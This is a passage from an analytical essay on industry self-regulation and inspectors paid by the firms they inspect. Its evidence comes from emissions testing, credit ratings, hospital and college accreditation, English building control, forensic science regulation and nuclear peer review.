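To find out whether certification had an effect, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek certification. They compared how the number of injuries and illnesses changed in each group. Certification reduced the total by 20%, and the number that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

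This is good evidence that a voluntary scheme can work, because the method controls for the characteristics the researchers could observe and any lasting differences they could not. It does not control for other changes that coincided with certification. For instance, a company that appoints a determined new safety manager might seek the certificate and also prevent injuries in unrelated ways. The injury figures also come from employers, so a change in how they keep records could distort the result.

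*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification in a sample of 211 listed American manufacturers, as did sales growth, productivity and profits. Such gains would give a firm its own reason to take the standard seriously, but they could also mean that firms tended to seek certification when they were already doing well.

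ISO 14001 is a similar standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues single out two studies of it as the most systematic, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006). Both followed certified and uncertified facilities over time and, using different methods, found that certified facilities reduced emissions more. King and others (2005) found that certification had a weak negative effect on improvement. The evidence on ISO 14001 is mixed, but more favourable than the evidence on Responsible Care and pollution.

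This difference is puzzling, because the trade association modelled its own certification on ISO 14001. It may be because firms choose ISO 14001 for themselves, whereas chemical companies had to accept certification to stay in an association that also lobbied for them. Some chemical companies may have wanted only to pass, like the German companies that bought the cheapest audit the law allowed. If so, making OHSAS 18001 compulsory by law would probably not have reduced injuries by 20% at the workplaces that had declined it.

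The entry requirements may also explain why dirtier firms joined Responsible Care while safer workplaces sought OHSAS 18001. A company could originally join Responsible Care by making a promise. OHSAS 18001 required an audit, which is easier for an already well-run workplace to pass.

### American hospitals and deemed status

Under deemed status, a hospital in the United States can show that it meets Medicare's conditions through accreditation instead of a state inspection, though the agency that runs Medicare describes accreditation as voluntary. The accreditor's standards must meet or exceed the federal ones (Federal Register notice, 2015).

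Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. They used the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over, admitted between 2014 and 2017 for 15 common medical conditions or six types of surgery. Healthcare Dive and the journalist Carolyn Crist reported these results:

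| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

Patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-reviewed hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, did no better than those accredited by other organizations. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not meaningfully associated with patient outcomes beyond slightly fewer readmissions.

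A difference of 0.4 percentage points in deaths from medical conditions is four patients in every 1,000, which would matter if accreditation were the cause. But hospitals choose their route, and Advisory Board (2018) reports that Ashish Jha, one of the study's authors, said large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation. Their resources alone might explain a gap of that size. The comparison could also understate any benefit of accreditation if these hospitals admit sicker patients and the records do not fully capture how ill they are.

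Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. This is reasonable for something like fire safety, which would hardly affect deaths from pneumonia in an ordinary year. He also cited a count of 170 studies of accreditation or certification, of which 79% were favourable and 2% negative. The count is less persuasive, because many studies with the same selection problem are no more reliable than one.

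*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes with accreditation and five that found no improvement. Some of the 15 compared hospitals by how closely they complied with accreditation standards. Patients died less often in hospitals that complied more closely, but a well-run hospital is likely to be good at both following standards and treating patients.

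Both groups of hospitals in Lam and colleagues' study had to satisfy the same federal conditions, so the study compares two ways of checking hospitals under one mandate. It does not show whether accreditation itself works, though the results are often read that way. The study would have found little difference whether both kinds of check saved many lives or neither saved any. To measure the mandate's effect, researchers would need hospitals that nobody checks, and Medicare does not pay such hospitals. The results suggest that patients come to no obvious harm when a private accreditor replaces a state inspector, at least while the government keeps the power to re-inspect.

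### What successful schemes have in common

OHSAS 18001 and ISO 14001 both required outside verification, which Responsible Care lacked during the years when its members' pollution compared badly with that of non-members. But adding it later made no measurable difference, so outside verification is not enough by itself. Auditors might have achieved more by measuring emissions than by examining management systems.

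King and Lenox argue that a scheme also needs penalties, imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge each firm. A trade association is poorly suited to impose them, partly because competition law often restricts how far rivals may punish one another. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear operators' peer reviews, which a government regulator backed. An expelled chemical company can still make chemicals, so expulsion, the usual penalty in a voluntary scheme, hurts it only if membership is valuable.

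Buyers can make membership valuable by refusing to buy from non-members. Viswanathan and colleagues note that buyers increasingly look to safety standards because injuries disrupt production. This pressure is probably weakest where the harm falls on third parties, such as pollution around a supplier's plant, unless campaigners or the buyer's own customers take an interest.

The remaining source of pressure is the threat of a law. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that effective programmes discipline their members through that threat or through pressure from campaign groups. He adds that they need impartial checks and forums where members can discuss problems and revise the rules. Responsible Care's forums held thousands of meetings a year, so forums cannot make up for missing penalties. An industry that sets up a scheme to avoid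 regulation also has less reason to honour it once the threat of a law has passed.

Governments can maintain the threat of regulation by linking the scheme to enforcement. According to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), regulators in Japan and Europe can encourage firms to join by threatening stricter rules. Mexico's Clean Industry Program instead rewards certified plants by letting them delay inspections and possible fines. A dirty plant has at least as much reason to want that delay as a clean one, so the programme protects the public only if auditors are willing to refuse certificates.

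## Inspectors chosen and paid by the firms they inspect

When firms choose their own inspectors, an inspector who refuses a certificate may lose the client to a more lenient competitor next time. Firms don't have to offer bribes to get leniency, because inspectors can see which of their competitors keep their customers.

Those being inspected can choose and pay their inspectors in a compulsory scheme, such as the MOT test, or in a voluntary one, such as the arrangement by which frontier AI developers generally choose their outside evaluators. A lenient inspector has more to lose in a voluntary scheme, because a certificate is worth paying for only while buyers trust it, and a certifier known for leniency may lose its business. When the law requires a certificate, one from the most lenient licensed inspector meets the requirement as well as any other.

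### When reputation keeps an inspector honest

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out when a certifier would refuse a bribe in order to protect its reputation. Suppose one producer a year brings a new product to market. The product is worth between nothing and £100 to consumers, with every value equally likely, and only the producer knows the value. A certifier can discover it at no cost and charges £25 to announce it. Producers with a product worth more than £50 pay for the certificate. The rest sell without one for £25, the average value of uncertified products. Half of all producers buy a certificate, so the certifier earns an average of £12.50 a year.

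A producer with a worthless product would pay up to £75 for a false certificate saying that it is worth £100, since it would sell for £25 without one. But consumers learn the truth once they use the product, and they never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future business is worth at least £75 to it today. Business that brings in £12.50 a year is worth that much if the certifier discounts future income by no more than 16.7% a year. If two certifiers share the work equally, each expects only £6.25 a year and stays honest only if its discount rate is no higher than 8.3%.

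Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, because a single certifier can stay honest at a lower fee than several can. This applies Klein and Leffler's argument about the price of quality to inspectors. Raising the fee above the £25 that maximises profit can make honesty easier, because some producers of fairly good products then go without a certificate. This raises the price of uncertified products and so reduces the bribe a cheat will pay.

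The argument depends on consumers quickly discovering every false certificate and caring about it. Someone with asthma cannot tell which cars made the air worse, let alone which garages passed them, and the car's owner may be glad that the garage was lenient.

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this market with two kinds of investors. Sophisticated investors allow for the agencies' incentive to exaggerate, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. An agency's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults. In the model, agencies are therefore most tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and defaults are less likely to expose a false rating.

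Competition between agencies can mislead trusting investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose that each agency's assessment is right 80% of the time. A bad investment then has a 20% chance of a good report from one agency, and a 36% chance of at least one good report from two agencies that make independent mistakes. If the borrower can see both reports and publish only the better one, trusting investors will buy more bad investments than they would with one agency. Bolton and colleagues found that a single agency was more efficient than two in a broad range of cases, although two ratings could in principle give investors more information.

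Making buyers pay instead is not an obvious improvement. Stahl and Strausz (2010), in *Who Should Pay for Certification?*, argue that sellers should pay because requesting certification signals that their product is good. But their argument does not require letting sellers pick a lenient certifier.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State leaves vehicle emissions tests to licensed private businesses, mostly repair shops. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price, but they could compete by passing more cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and their repairs were worth far more than the fee. The paper cites service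 and repair costs of over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. At the typical gross margin of 50%, a garage that did all that work would make a gross profit of about $1,100 a year, a hundred times the $11 fee.

Of all vehicles tested, 93% passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should fail. Controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood raised the estimate to 0.09 points. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising with each additional rival up to about the sixth.

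Leniency explains the higher pass rates in busy areas better than innocent causes do, such as garages learning from one another how to do better repairs. Some stations, such as those run by police departments and utilities, test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with more stations nearby. Nearby rivals also did not affect the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch garages. New stations, which badly need customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

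The best evidence comes from a test rule that differs by model year. The tester reads the car's computer, and a dishonest mechanic can erase the stored faults first. The car must then be driven for a while before the computer completes its self-checks again. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick is harder on newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

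The effect of each rival is small, and it does not measure all the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies estimating that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed tailpipe tests, an older and more easily manipulated method. The study probably captures only part of the effect of competition, because customers of a garage with no rival within two blocks can still drive a mile to another one.

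### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds for most of the twentieth century. Fitch, a smaller agency, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 but about one in three by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this variation to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

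Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings as Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five moved up one step on the rating scale, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the estimate fell to one in nine and was only weakly significant.

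The ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one analysis, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Companies could not have caused this by hiding low ratings, since Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in America, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, as in Strausz's model. An inaccurate rating can also take a long time to damage an agency's reputation, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before repayment is due.

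Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for borrowing, but something they did not measure could still have affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined their finding about competition and ratings with this problem in mind, so basing a policy on the original study alone would be unwise.

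More competition has not made every kind of rating worse. Becker and Milbourn mention a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative after S&P entered a market dominated by one agency. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that ratings by Moody's and S&P rose after Fitch gained market share, but fell after a fourth agency, DBRS, which seemed relatively lenient, gained share. The established agencies may have responded to a lenient rival by becoming stricter, the kind of competition Havighurst hoped to see among accreditors. The same study suggests that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

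### Grenfell Tower and English building control

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. In its 2024 final report, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that manufacturers had marketed building materials dishonestly. It also criticised two bodies that certified such products, the British Board of Agrément and Local Authority Building Control (LABC), for failing to examine the manufacturers' information with enough care, rigour and independence. According to the trade magazine SpecFinish, the Inquiry concluded that certifiers had not kept commercial pressure separate from their duty to provide assurance.

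The Inquiry found a similar problem in building control, the system that checks whether construction work meets the legal standard. The Building Act 1984 allowed developers to use a private inspector instead of the local council. The Inquiry concluded that private inspectors' incentive to win and keep clients conflicted with their duty to the public. Councils had to compete for the same work, so their inspectors faced a similar conflict. Many clients, contractors and architects had come to regard building control mainly as a source of advice.

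At Grenfell, the building control service belonged to the council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, so the fire is not a simple case of a developer picking a lenient private firm. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026) points to a different conflict of interest there, which arises when a council enforces the rules on large building projects that it also runs.

The government set up this panel because the Inquiry had asked for an independent review of whether organisations with a commercial interest should carry out building control, and whether a national authority should do it instead. In May 2026 the panel recommended that developers should eventually lose the right to choose their inspectors. About 80 private firms and close to 250 councils now share the work. The panel recommended transferring their legal functions to fewer, larger public bodies, overseen by a national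 regulator. Planning Portal's *Building control at a turning point* (2026) explains that these bodies would allocate work according to competence, capacity and risk. During the transition developers could state a preference, but the new bodies would decide. Private firms could continue to provide services to clients.

The panel found some evidence that private firms were charging too little for work and not inspecting it enough. When such a firm goes out of business, the council takes back responsibility for its unfinished projects. The panel relied on a public call for evidence, regional visits, and meetings with inspectors and their representatives. These methods can show that inspectors feel pressure from clients, but cannot measure how many extra defects the pressure causes.

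The UK government accepted the panel's overall diagnosis in its initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), and promised to analyse the recommendations further and consult where necessary. Owners of higher-risk buildings, such as tall blocks of flats, have already lost the right to choose who checks building work, because the Building Safety Act 2022 led to a public regulator taking over building control for those buildings. Developers can still choose for most other building work.

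### American college accreditors

An American college can teach without accreditation if its state allows it to operate. But its students cannot receive federal grants or loans unless an accreditor recognised by the US Department of Education has approved the college. Few colleges could survive without that money, so for most of them accreditation is not really voluntary. Colleges pay dues and fees to the accreditors, and staff from other colleges carry out many of the reviews.

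Some fear that more accreditors would mean lower standards, because every recognised accreditor gives access to the same federal money and a weak college therefore has good reason to look for the easiest. They cite the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, which accredited campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain that collapsed in 2015 after regulators accused it of misleading students about their job prospects. The US Department of Education withdrew the accreditor's recognition in 2016, restored it in 2018 and withdrew it again in 2022. This history shows that a discredited accreditor can survive for years, but it doesn't show that competition made the accreditor lenient.

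Federal law already restricts shopping for an accreditor. A college that wants to change accreditors must show reasonable cause. One that loses its accreditation for cause must generally wait two years before it can return to the aid programme through another accreditor.

The other side says the existing accreditors behave like a cartel. Until 2020, the main accreditors of traditional colleges each covered a separate region, so most of these colleges had little choice of accreditor. A new college may have to satisfy a body that its future competitors fund and help to run. Leland's argument about professions applies here, because an accreditor that controls access to federal aid can keep rivals out by setting requirements that cost more than they are worth to students. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the department to recognise new accreditors and make switching easier. Two months later,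 public university systems in six southern states announced plans for their own accreditor. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented it as a way to break up a cartel.

Both criticisms may be right, since an association of colleges could be hard on newcomers and easy on its existing members. In that case, new accreditors would help good colleges enter but might also make it easier for bad ones to stay. An accreditor founded by the universities it will inspect also has a conflict of interest. A useful test would be to compare graduation and loan repayment rates over time at colleges that switch accreditors and at similar colleges that don't.

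### Remedies and their costs

The proposed remedies work in different ways, and each has a cost or leaves some of the problem in place.

| Remedy | How it might help | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A firm cannot leave a strict inspector | The inspector may lack the right expertise |
| Pooled fees | The inspector's pay does not come from the firm | Someone must collect and manage a levy |
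| Fixed fees | Inspectors cannot win work by charging less | They can still win it by being lenient |
| Re-inspection | False results come to light | It needs a second group of competent, honest inspectors |
| Rotation | A new inspector may expose the last one's mistakes | Each inspector has to learn about the firm afresh |
| Liability | The inspector pays for harm it should have prevented | Harm may appear late or be hard to trace |
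| Public inspectors | The inspector has no client to lose | Governments may underfund inspection or own what they inspect |

The strongest evidence is for random assignment, pooled fees and re-inspection, which the Gujarat trial tested only as a package. The English panel's plan is similar to random assignment but matches inspectors to jobs, so a specialist in house extensions should not be sent to inspect a hospital. But a developer could influence the choice by putting pressure on whoever makes the match, which a lottery would prevent.

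New York's experience shows that a fixed fee is not enough if the inspector also sells repairs to the same customer. Banning testing stations from doing repairs would remove this conflict of interest, but drivers would have to go to two places. For credit ratings, Bolton and colleagues favour paying the agency before it proposes a rating, so that its fee does not depend on a favourable result. In their model this stops agencies from inflating ratings, but borrowers could still hide bad ratings, so they would also require every rating to be published. Since an agency paid in advance has less reason to invest in accuracy, they suggest that regulators should oversee its methods too.

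Re-inspection has to examine the inspector's results as well as the premises. New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 overt and undercover checks of testing stations in 2010. After these checks and complaints from customers, the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year, but the stations still responded to competition by passing more of the older cars. The engineers in Gujarat, by contrast, repeated the auditors' measurements. A test that is harder to falsify also helps, and it may cost less than either kind of re-inspection. When New York's rules allowed one incomplete self-check instead of two, the effect of local competition almost disappeared.

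Rotating auditors seems weak by itself, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports. Factories still chose their next auditor, so an auditor known for strictness could expect less work from other factories too.

There is little direct evidence on liability for inspectors. The liability that worked well in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market applied to sellers and took effect automatically. Someone who sues an inspector also has to prove that a careful inspection would have revealed the fault. The threat of ruin does not always prevent misconduct. Strausz gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts and collapsed after the scandal. Heavy liability could also drive inspectors out of the market or lead them to demand unnecessary work to protect themselves.

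The trials in Kenya and the studies in California show that public inspectors can improve safety when they have the resources to visit and the power to impose penalties. English councils often lack those resources. The panel says their building control services have been progressively neglected and that enforcement is rare and uneven. It also warns that its reforms would add layers of oversight, and that moving too fast could destabilise the system while the country is trying to build 1.5 million homes. Ending developers' choice of inspector would remove one reason for leniency, but a public inspector with too many sites to visit could still miss the same faults.

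## Case histories: forensic science, nuclear power and garment factories

Forensic science in England and Wales has moved from a voluntary regime to a mandatory one. From 2011 laboratories could choose whether to follow a national code of practice on quality, and since October 2023 a new version of the code has had legal force. UKAS has been the accreditor throughout, so a change of accreditor cannot explain any difference between the two periods.

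Forensic work ranges from DNA profiling to recovering deleted messages from a phone. Police forces do some of it themselves and buy the rest from companies. A detective or a juror can rarely tell whether a laboratory has tested its methods properly.

### A standard without powers

The government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator in July 2007 to advise on quality. The first code of practice followed in December 2011 (Forensic Science Regulator, 2024). Organisations that followed it had to test their methods, show that their staff were competent, document their procedures and audit themselves. UKAS then assessed them against the code and international standards, but the regulator could not make anyone comply.

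After the state-owned Forensic Science Service closed in 2012, police forces had to buy forensic services from competing companies or do more of the work themselves. The Home Office's *Forensic Science Regulator Impact Assessment* (2021) reports that spending on forensics fell, partly because of this competition and partly because the police sent fewer items for analysis.

Buyers often gave laboratories little reason to seek accreditation. Gillian Tully, the regulator from 2014 to 2021, reports in her *Annual Report 17 November 2017* (2019) that two digital forensics companies had earned broad accreditation, but the police renewed a large contract with a provider that had much less. Defence solicitors working on legal aid generally had to accept the lowest quote, so an expert who spent money on quality risked losing work to one who did not. Legal aid paid a drug expert £72 an hour, which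 had to cover salary, pension, premises, equipment and insurance.

Low prices also made the supply of forensic work fragile. Key Forensic Services, one of the main commercial laboratories, went into administration in early 2018. The police paid for it to finish work in progress, but its rivals could not absorb all the new work, so each force had to accept a cap on how much it could submit. Tully saw some evidence that errors increased during this period, but she could not say the collapse had caused them.

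### Missed deadlines

Fingerprint bureaux, which compare marks from crime scenes with known prints, had four years' notice that they should gain accreditation by October 2018. The regulator paid for workshops to help them prepare. A year before the deadline, every bureau reported that it was on track, but only three in England and Wales gained accreditation in time.

By then the government was turning a European decision into British law, which would require accreditation for fingerprint work from 25 March 2019. Police leaders began a coordinated effort to meet that deadline, and Tully expected about 80% of bureaux to meet it. She concluded that some organisations will meet a standard only when the law requires it, and that it would be hard to make a clearer case for giving the regulator legal powers.

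The timing supports her, since the bureaux had ignored years of encouragement and then moved within months once a law was coming. But they also had more national technical help than before, and some of the effort was diverted from other work. Police forces had too few people to work on everything at once, so progress in digital forensics, which had no such law, slowed markedly. The effect of a legal deadline for one activity may therefore overstate what a law covering every activity would achieve.

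The voluntary code had some effect. The number of organisations accredited to it rose from 19 to 37 in the year to November 2018, and Tully says an earlier deadline, in 2017, prompted a significant increase. Nobody knew how many organisations had no accreditation at all, because there was no register of forensic providers.

Small firms said they could not afford to comply. Tully supported a pilot scheme for them to share a management system and review one another's work, but her advisory council unanimously rejected a lower standard for them. Firms of every size had reported or attracted complaints about quality, and a wrong result from a sole trader can do as much damage in court as one from a large laboratory.

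A House of Commons committee first called for legal powers in 2011 and again in 2013 and 2016, and the government promised them in 2016. A backbench MP's 2018 bill stalled, and Parliament finally passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in April 2021. In her last report as regulator, Tully was still warning that no provider of image comparison held the correct accreditation, according to The Justice Gap's *‘Inexcusable’ failures in capacity in forensics market, reports watchdog*.

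### What the law requires and what it costs

The Act does not ban laboratories that fail to meet the code. Since 2 October 2023, anyone doing forensic work that the code covers has had to declare whether they comply and, if not, what they have done to reduce the risk of error. A court may take non-compliance into account when deciding whether to admit the evidence. The regulator can investigate and serve an enforceable notice only where the work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or a trial. The regime is therefore less strict than a mandatory standard that automatically penalises non-compliance.

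The Home Office expected some providers to take advantage of this. In its impact assessment, it estimated that 78 providers had no accreditation and that 70% of them would comply, while the rest would risk enforcement. It put the total cost at £13.1 million over ten years, with a range of £4.1 million to £30.1 million.

Most of the 78 were very small private firms. On the Home Office's figures, such a firm would spend about £38,000 at the start on assessment and new procedures, then about £18,000 in a typical year on fees, an internal audit and someone's time to manage quality. At the legal aid rate of £72 an hour, it would need 250 hours of work to cover the yearly cost alone.

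The Home Office did not quantify the benefits, because nobody knows how many miscarriages of justice poor forensic work causes. It argued that the law would pay for itself by preventing a handful of large failures. It cited Randox Testing Services, where the discovery of manipulated data meant the police might have to retest samples from more than 10,000 cases. It also warned that under a voluntary code, firms could save money by not complying and so push the whole market towards the lowest possible quality.

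That warning fits the contracts Tully described. The argument about large failures is weaker, because it assumes that accreditation would have prevented them. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Gary Pugh, regulator from 2021 to 2025, described the largest quality failure of his time in office, which led to the withdrawal of 1,700 drug-driving prosecutions. The company responsible, which had reported the problem itself, was fully accredited and appeared to comply with the code.

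### Compliance before the code took effect

In June 2023, four months before the code came into force, the regulator surveyed organisations about 34 activities the code would cover and estimated the share of casework that already complied. The share was at least 75% in 22 activities, and at least 90% in 12 of those, including DNA analysis, handwriting and gunshot residue. Much of traditional laboratory science therefore met the standard before it was legally binding, although the Act had passed two years earlier and some laboratories may have been preparing for it.

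Seven activities were below 50%. The table compares three of them with fingerprint comparison.

| Activity | Deadline under the voluntary code | Estimated compliance, June 2023 | Legal or practical changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint comparison | October 2018 | 75–89% | Separate legal requirement from March 2019 |
| Crime scene examination | 2020, later moved to 2022 | 43% | Regulator suspended the accreditation requirement for a time in 2025 |
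| Recovering data from digital devices | 2017 | 19% | Digital work still had the lowest compliance in December 2025 |
| Specialist video analysis | 2017 | 2% | 15 police organisations stopped estimating speeds from CCTV |

Fingerprint comparison and data recovery both missed their voluntary deadlines, but fingerprint comparison, which then came under a specific law, was far ahead by 2023. The law may explain the difference, but so may the fact that fingerprint bureaux are long-established units doing one kind of work. The survey answers were also self-reported, and the regulator did not check them.

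### Why digital forensics is hard to regulate

Tully's 2019 report describes a case in which a police officer showed a court a compilation of CCTV footage and invited the jury to see a knife in someone's hand. A defence expert found frames missing from the compilation in which the object lit up as it hit the floor, so it was more likely to be a phone.

Unlike DNA analysis, which is done in a laboratory with a manager and a fixed set of methods, digital forensic work happens all over a police force, on devices that keep changing. In 2023, 59 organisations were recovering data from phones and computers, each testing its own methods and writing its own procedures. Most specialist units planned to comply with the code, but they told the regulator about colleagues elsewhere in their force who had not heard of it or did not intend to follow it. Pugh told the House of Lords Science and Technology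 Committee that some people offered him information on condition that he did not tell another unit in their own force.

When Pugh asked the forces to report every unit, the measured rate of compliance fell because the figures now included units that had previously been left out, not because the work had become worse. Comparing compliance rates before and after the law could therefore make the law look harmful when it had only improved the records.

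Pugh also doubts that accreditation can cover all of this work. He expects that every detective will need to recover data, and thinks accrediting each of them would be too onerous. He suggests letting front-line officers do simple recovery under lighter rules and send anything difficult, such as recovering deleted files, to specialists.

The routine collection of CCTV footage already works in a similar way, because officers can follow a framework written by police chiefs instead of seeking accreditation. The 2023 survey found that many forces did not understand the framework, and their estimates of their own compliance ranged from 0% to 90%. Pugh then made clear that his enforcement powers applied to this work too. He said that more than 70,000 officers had since met the framework's requirements, and his successor, Marc Bailey, later put the number at 120,000. The powers seem to have made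 forces take the framework more seriously, although the number of trained officers is weak evidence of how well they collect footage.

### What the powers have changed

The clearest effect so far has been on estimates of vehicle speed from CCTV footage, which can decide a dangerous driving case. When Pugh wrote to the organisations doing this work about the risks, 15 police organisations stopped immediately, and he told them to review their past cases. Other forces and private companies then took over many of their current cases. Bailey found that compliance varied among the private companies, so some of the risk may have moved to them.

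Accreditation has spread more slowly. Matt Gantley, the chief executive of UKAS, told the committee that the number of accredited forensic bodies rose from 71 in 2020 to 92 in late 2025. The share that complied with the code barely changed, from 68% to 67%, which implies that the number of compliant bodies rose from about 48 to about 62. The earlier rise from 19 to 37, in a single year under the voluntary system, was larger, but the organisations that found the standard easiest probably joined first.

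Laboratories now report more problems. Tully received 84 reports of quality issues in 2017–18, and by December 2025 Bailey was receiving three or four a week. Many of the recent reports describe near misses, which suggests that laboratories have become more open, but the rise in reports does not establish whether the number of actual errors rose or fell.

The courts have so far made little use of the code. Pugh said that lawyers had rarely challenged evidence from non-compliant providers, partly because of the backlog of criminal cases. Until they do so more often, an organisation that declares non-compliance may suffer no consequence. The regulator's office also has only 14 staff to oversee what it expected to be more than 100 organisations. Bailey told the committee that his powers were adequate, but that he would like formal powers of inspection and penalties that rise with the size of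 the organisation, so that a large one could not ignore them.

### Cost and capacity

Practitioners and lawyers have complained that the system costs too much for what it achieves. A committee member quoted a report that called the accreditation process "over-engineered" and disproportionate. The report was by the Westminster Commission, an inquiry into miscarriages of justice. Another member said witnesses had described practitioners leaving because they could not meet the requirements with the money available.

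Gantley replied that UKAS charges its smallest forensic clients about £6,000 a year and most commonly charges about £20,000, enough to cover its costs. UKAS is paid by the organisations it assesses, like the inspectors who compete for clients in other industries, but its clients cannot switch to another British accreditor if it is strict. Gantley's figures leave out the laboratory's own spending on staff time and testing, which made up more than half of the yearly cost in the Home Office's estimate for a very small firm. Pugh thought that some organisations had created unnecessary costs for themselves by treating accreditation as a badge and building overly complicated systems. Bailey said that most of the complaints he had heard were anecdotal and that he had no good figures on the burden.

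The critics were right about at least the rules for crime scenes, which Pugh accepted had been ineffective because they treated a burgled house like a laboratory. The second version of the code, which took effect in October 2025, added rules written for scenes and suspended the accreditation requirement while forces adapted. In written evidence to Parliament in January 2026, the Forensic Science Regulator said that international standards had also proved inappropriate for some other activities, and that he was developing interim "working standards" for them.

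According to the same evidence, the market has very little competition left. The police are believed to do three-quarters of the work, and one company does 90% of the rest. The police are also the main customer of the companies they compete with. Higher compliance costs may have helped large providers, but the closure of the state laboratory, low prices and the police's decisions to take work in-house all predate the regulator's powers.

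In February 2026 the Lords committee warned that the forensic science system was collapsing. The Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences reports that the committee criticised poor oversight of police laboratories and found a backlog of more than 20,000 digital devices, which had barely improved for years. The barrister James Miller, in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026), calls the government's response lacklustre. A legal standard cannot clear a backlog by itself, and may increase it if the people who examine phones also have to write the procedures.

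### Nuclear operators and their shared risk

When one forensic laboratory makes a serious mistake, its competitors may gain its customers. But after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, another accident at the worst-run American nuclear plant could have turned the public and politicians against every operator. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of the industry *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared risk. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay if an accident at any American reactor causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance.

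The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches the plant's staff at work and gives the plant a confidential grade. Rees describes how the chief executives met each year and saw one another's grades, which embarrassed those at the bottom. Bad grades can also cost a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

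Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment, and its two most senior executives left in 1988. Rees argues that INPO depends on the regulator because a company that ignores its peers knows the government can close its plant.

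The two bodies have also shared oversight of training. In 1985 the regulator decided to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing its own rule. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required mandatory standards, and in 1993 the regulator issued a rule that plants could satisfy through INPO accreditation. The arrangement resembles deemed status for hospitals.

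Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and there were no non-members to compare against. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Government inspections had missed the damage too.

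Other industries may find INPO hard to copy. Most of its founding members were electricity companies with regional monopolies, so they could share their methods and failures without helping rivals take their customers. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling but recognised that oil companies compete much more directly and guard their technology.

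### Binding promises in Bangladesh

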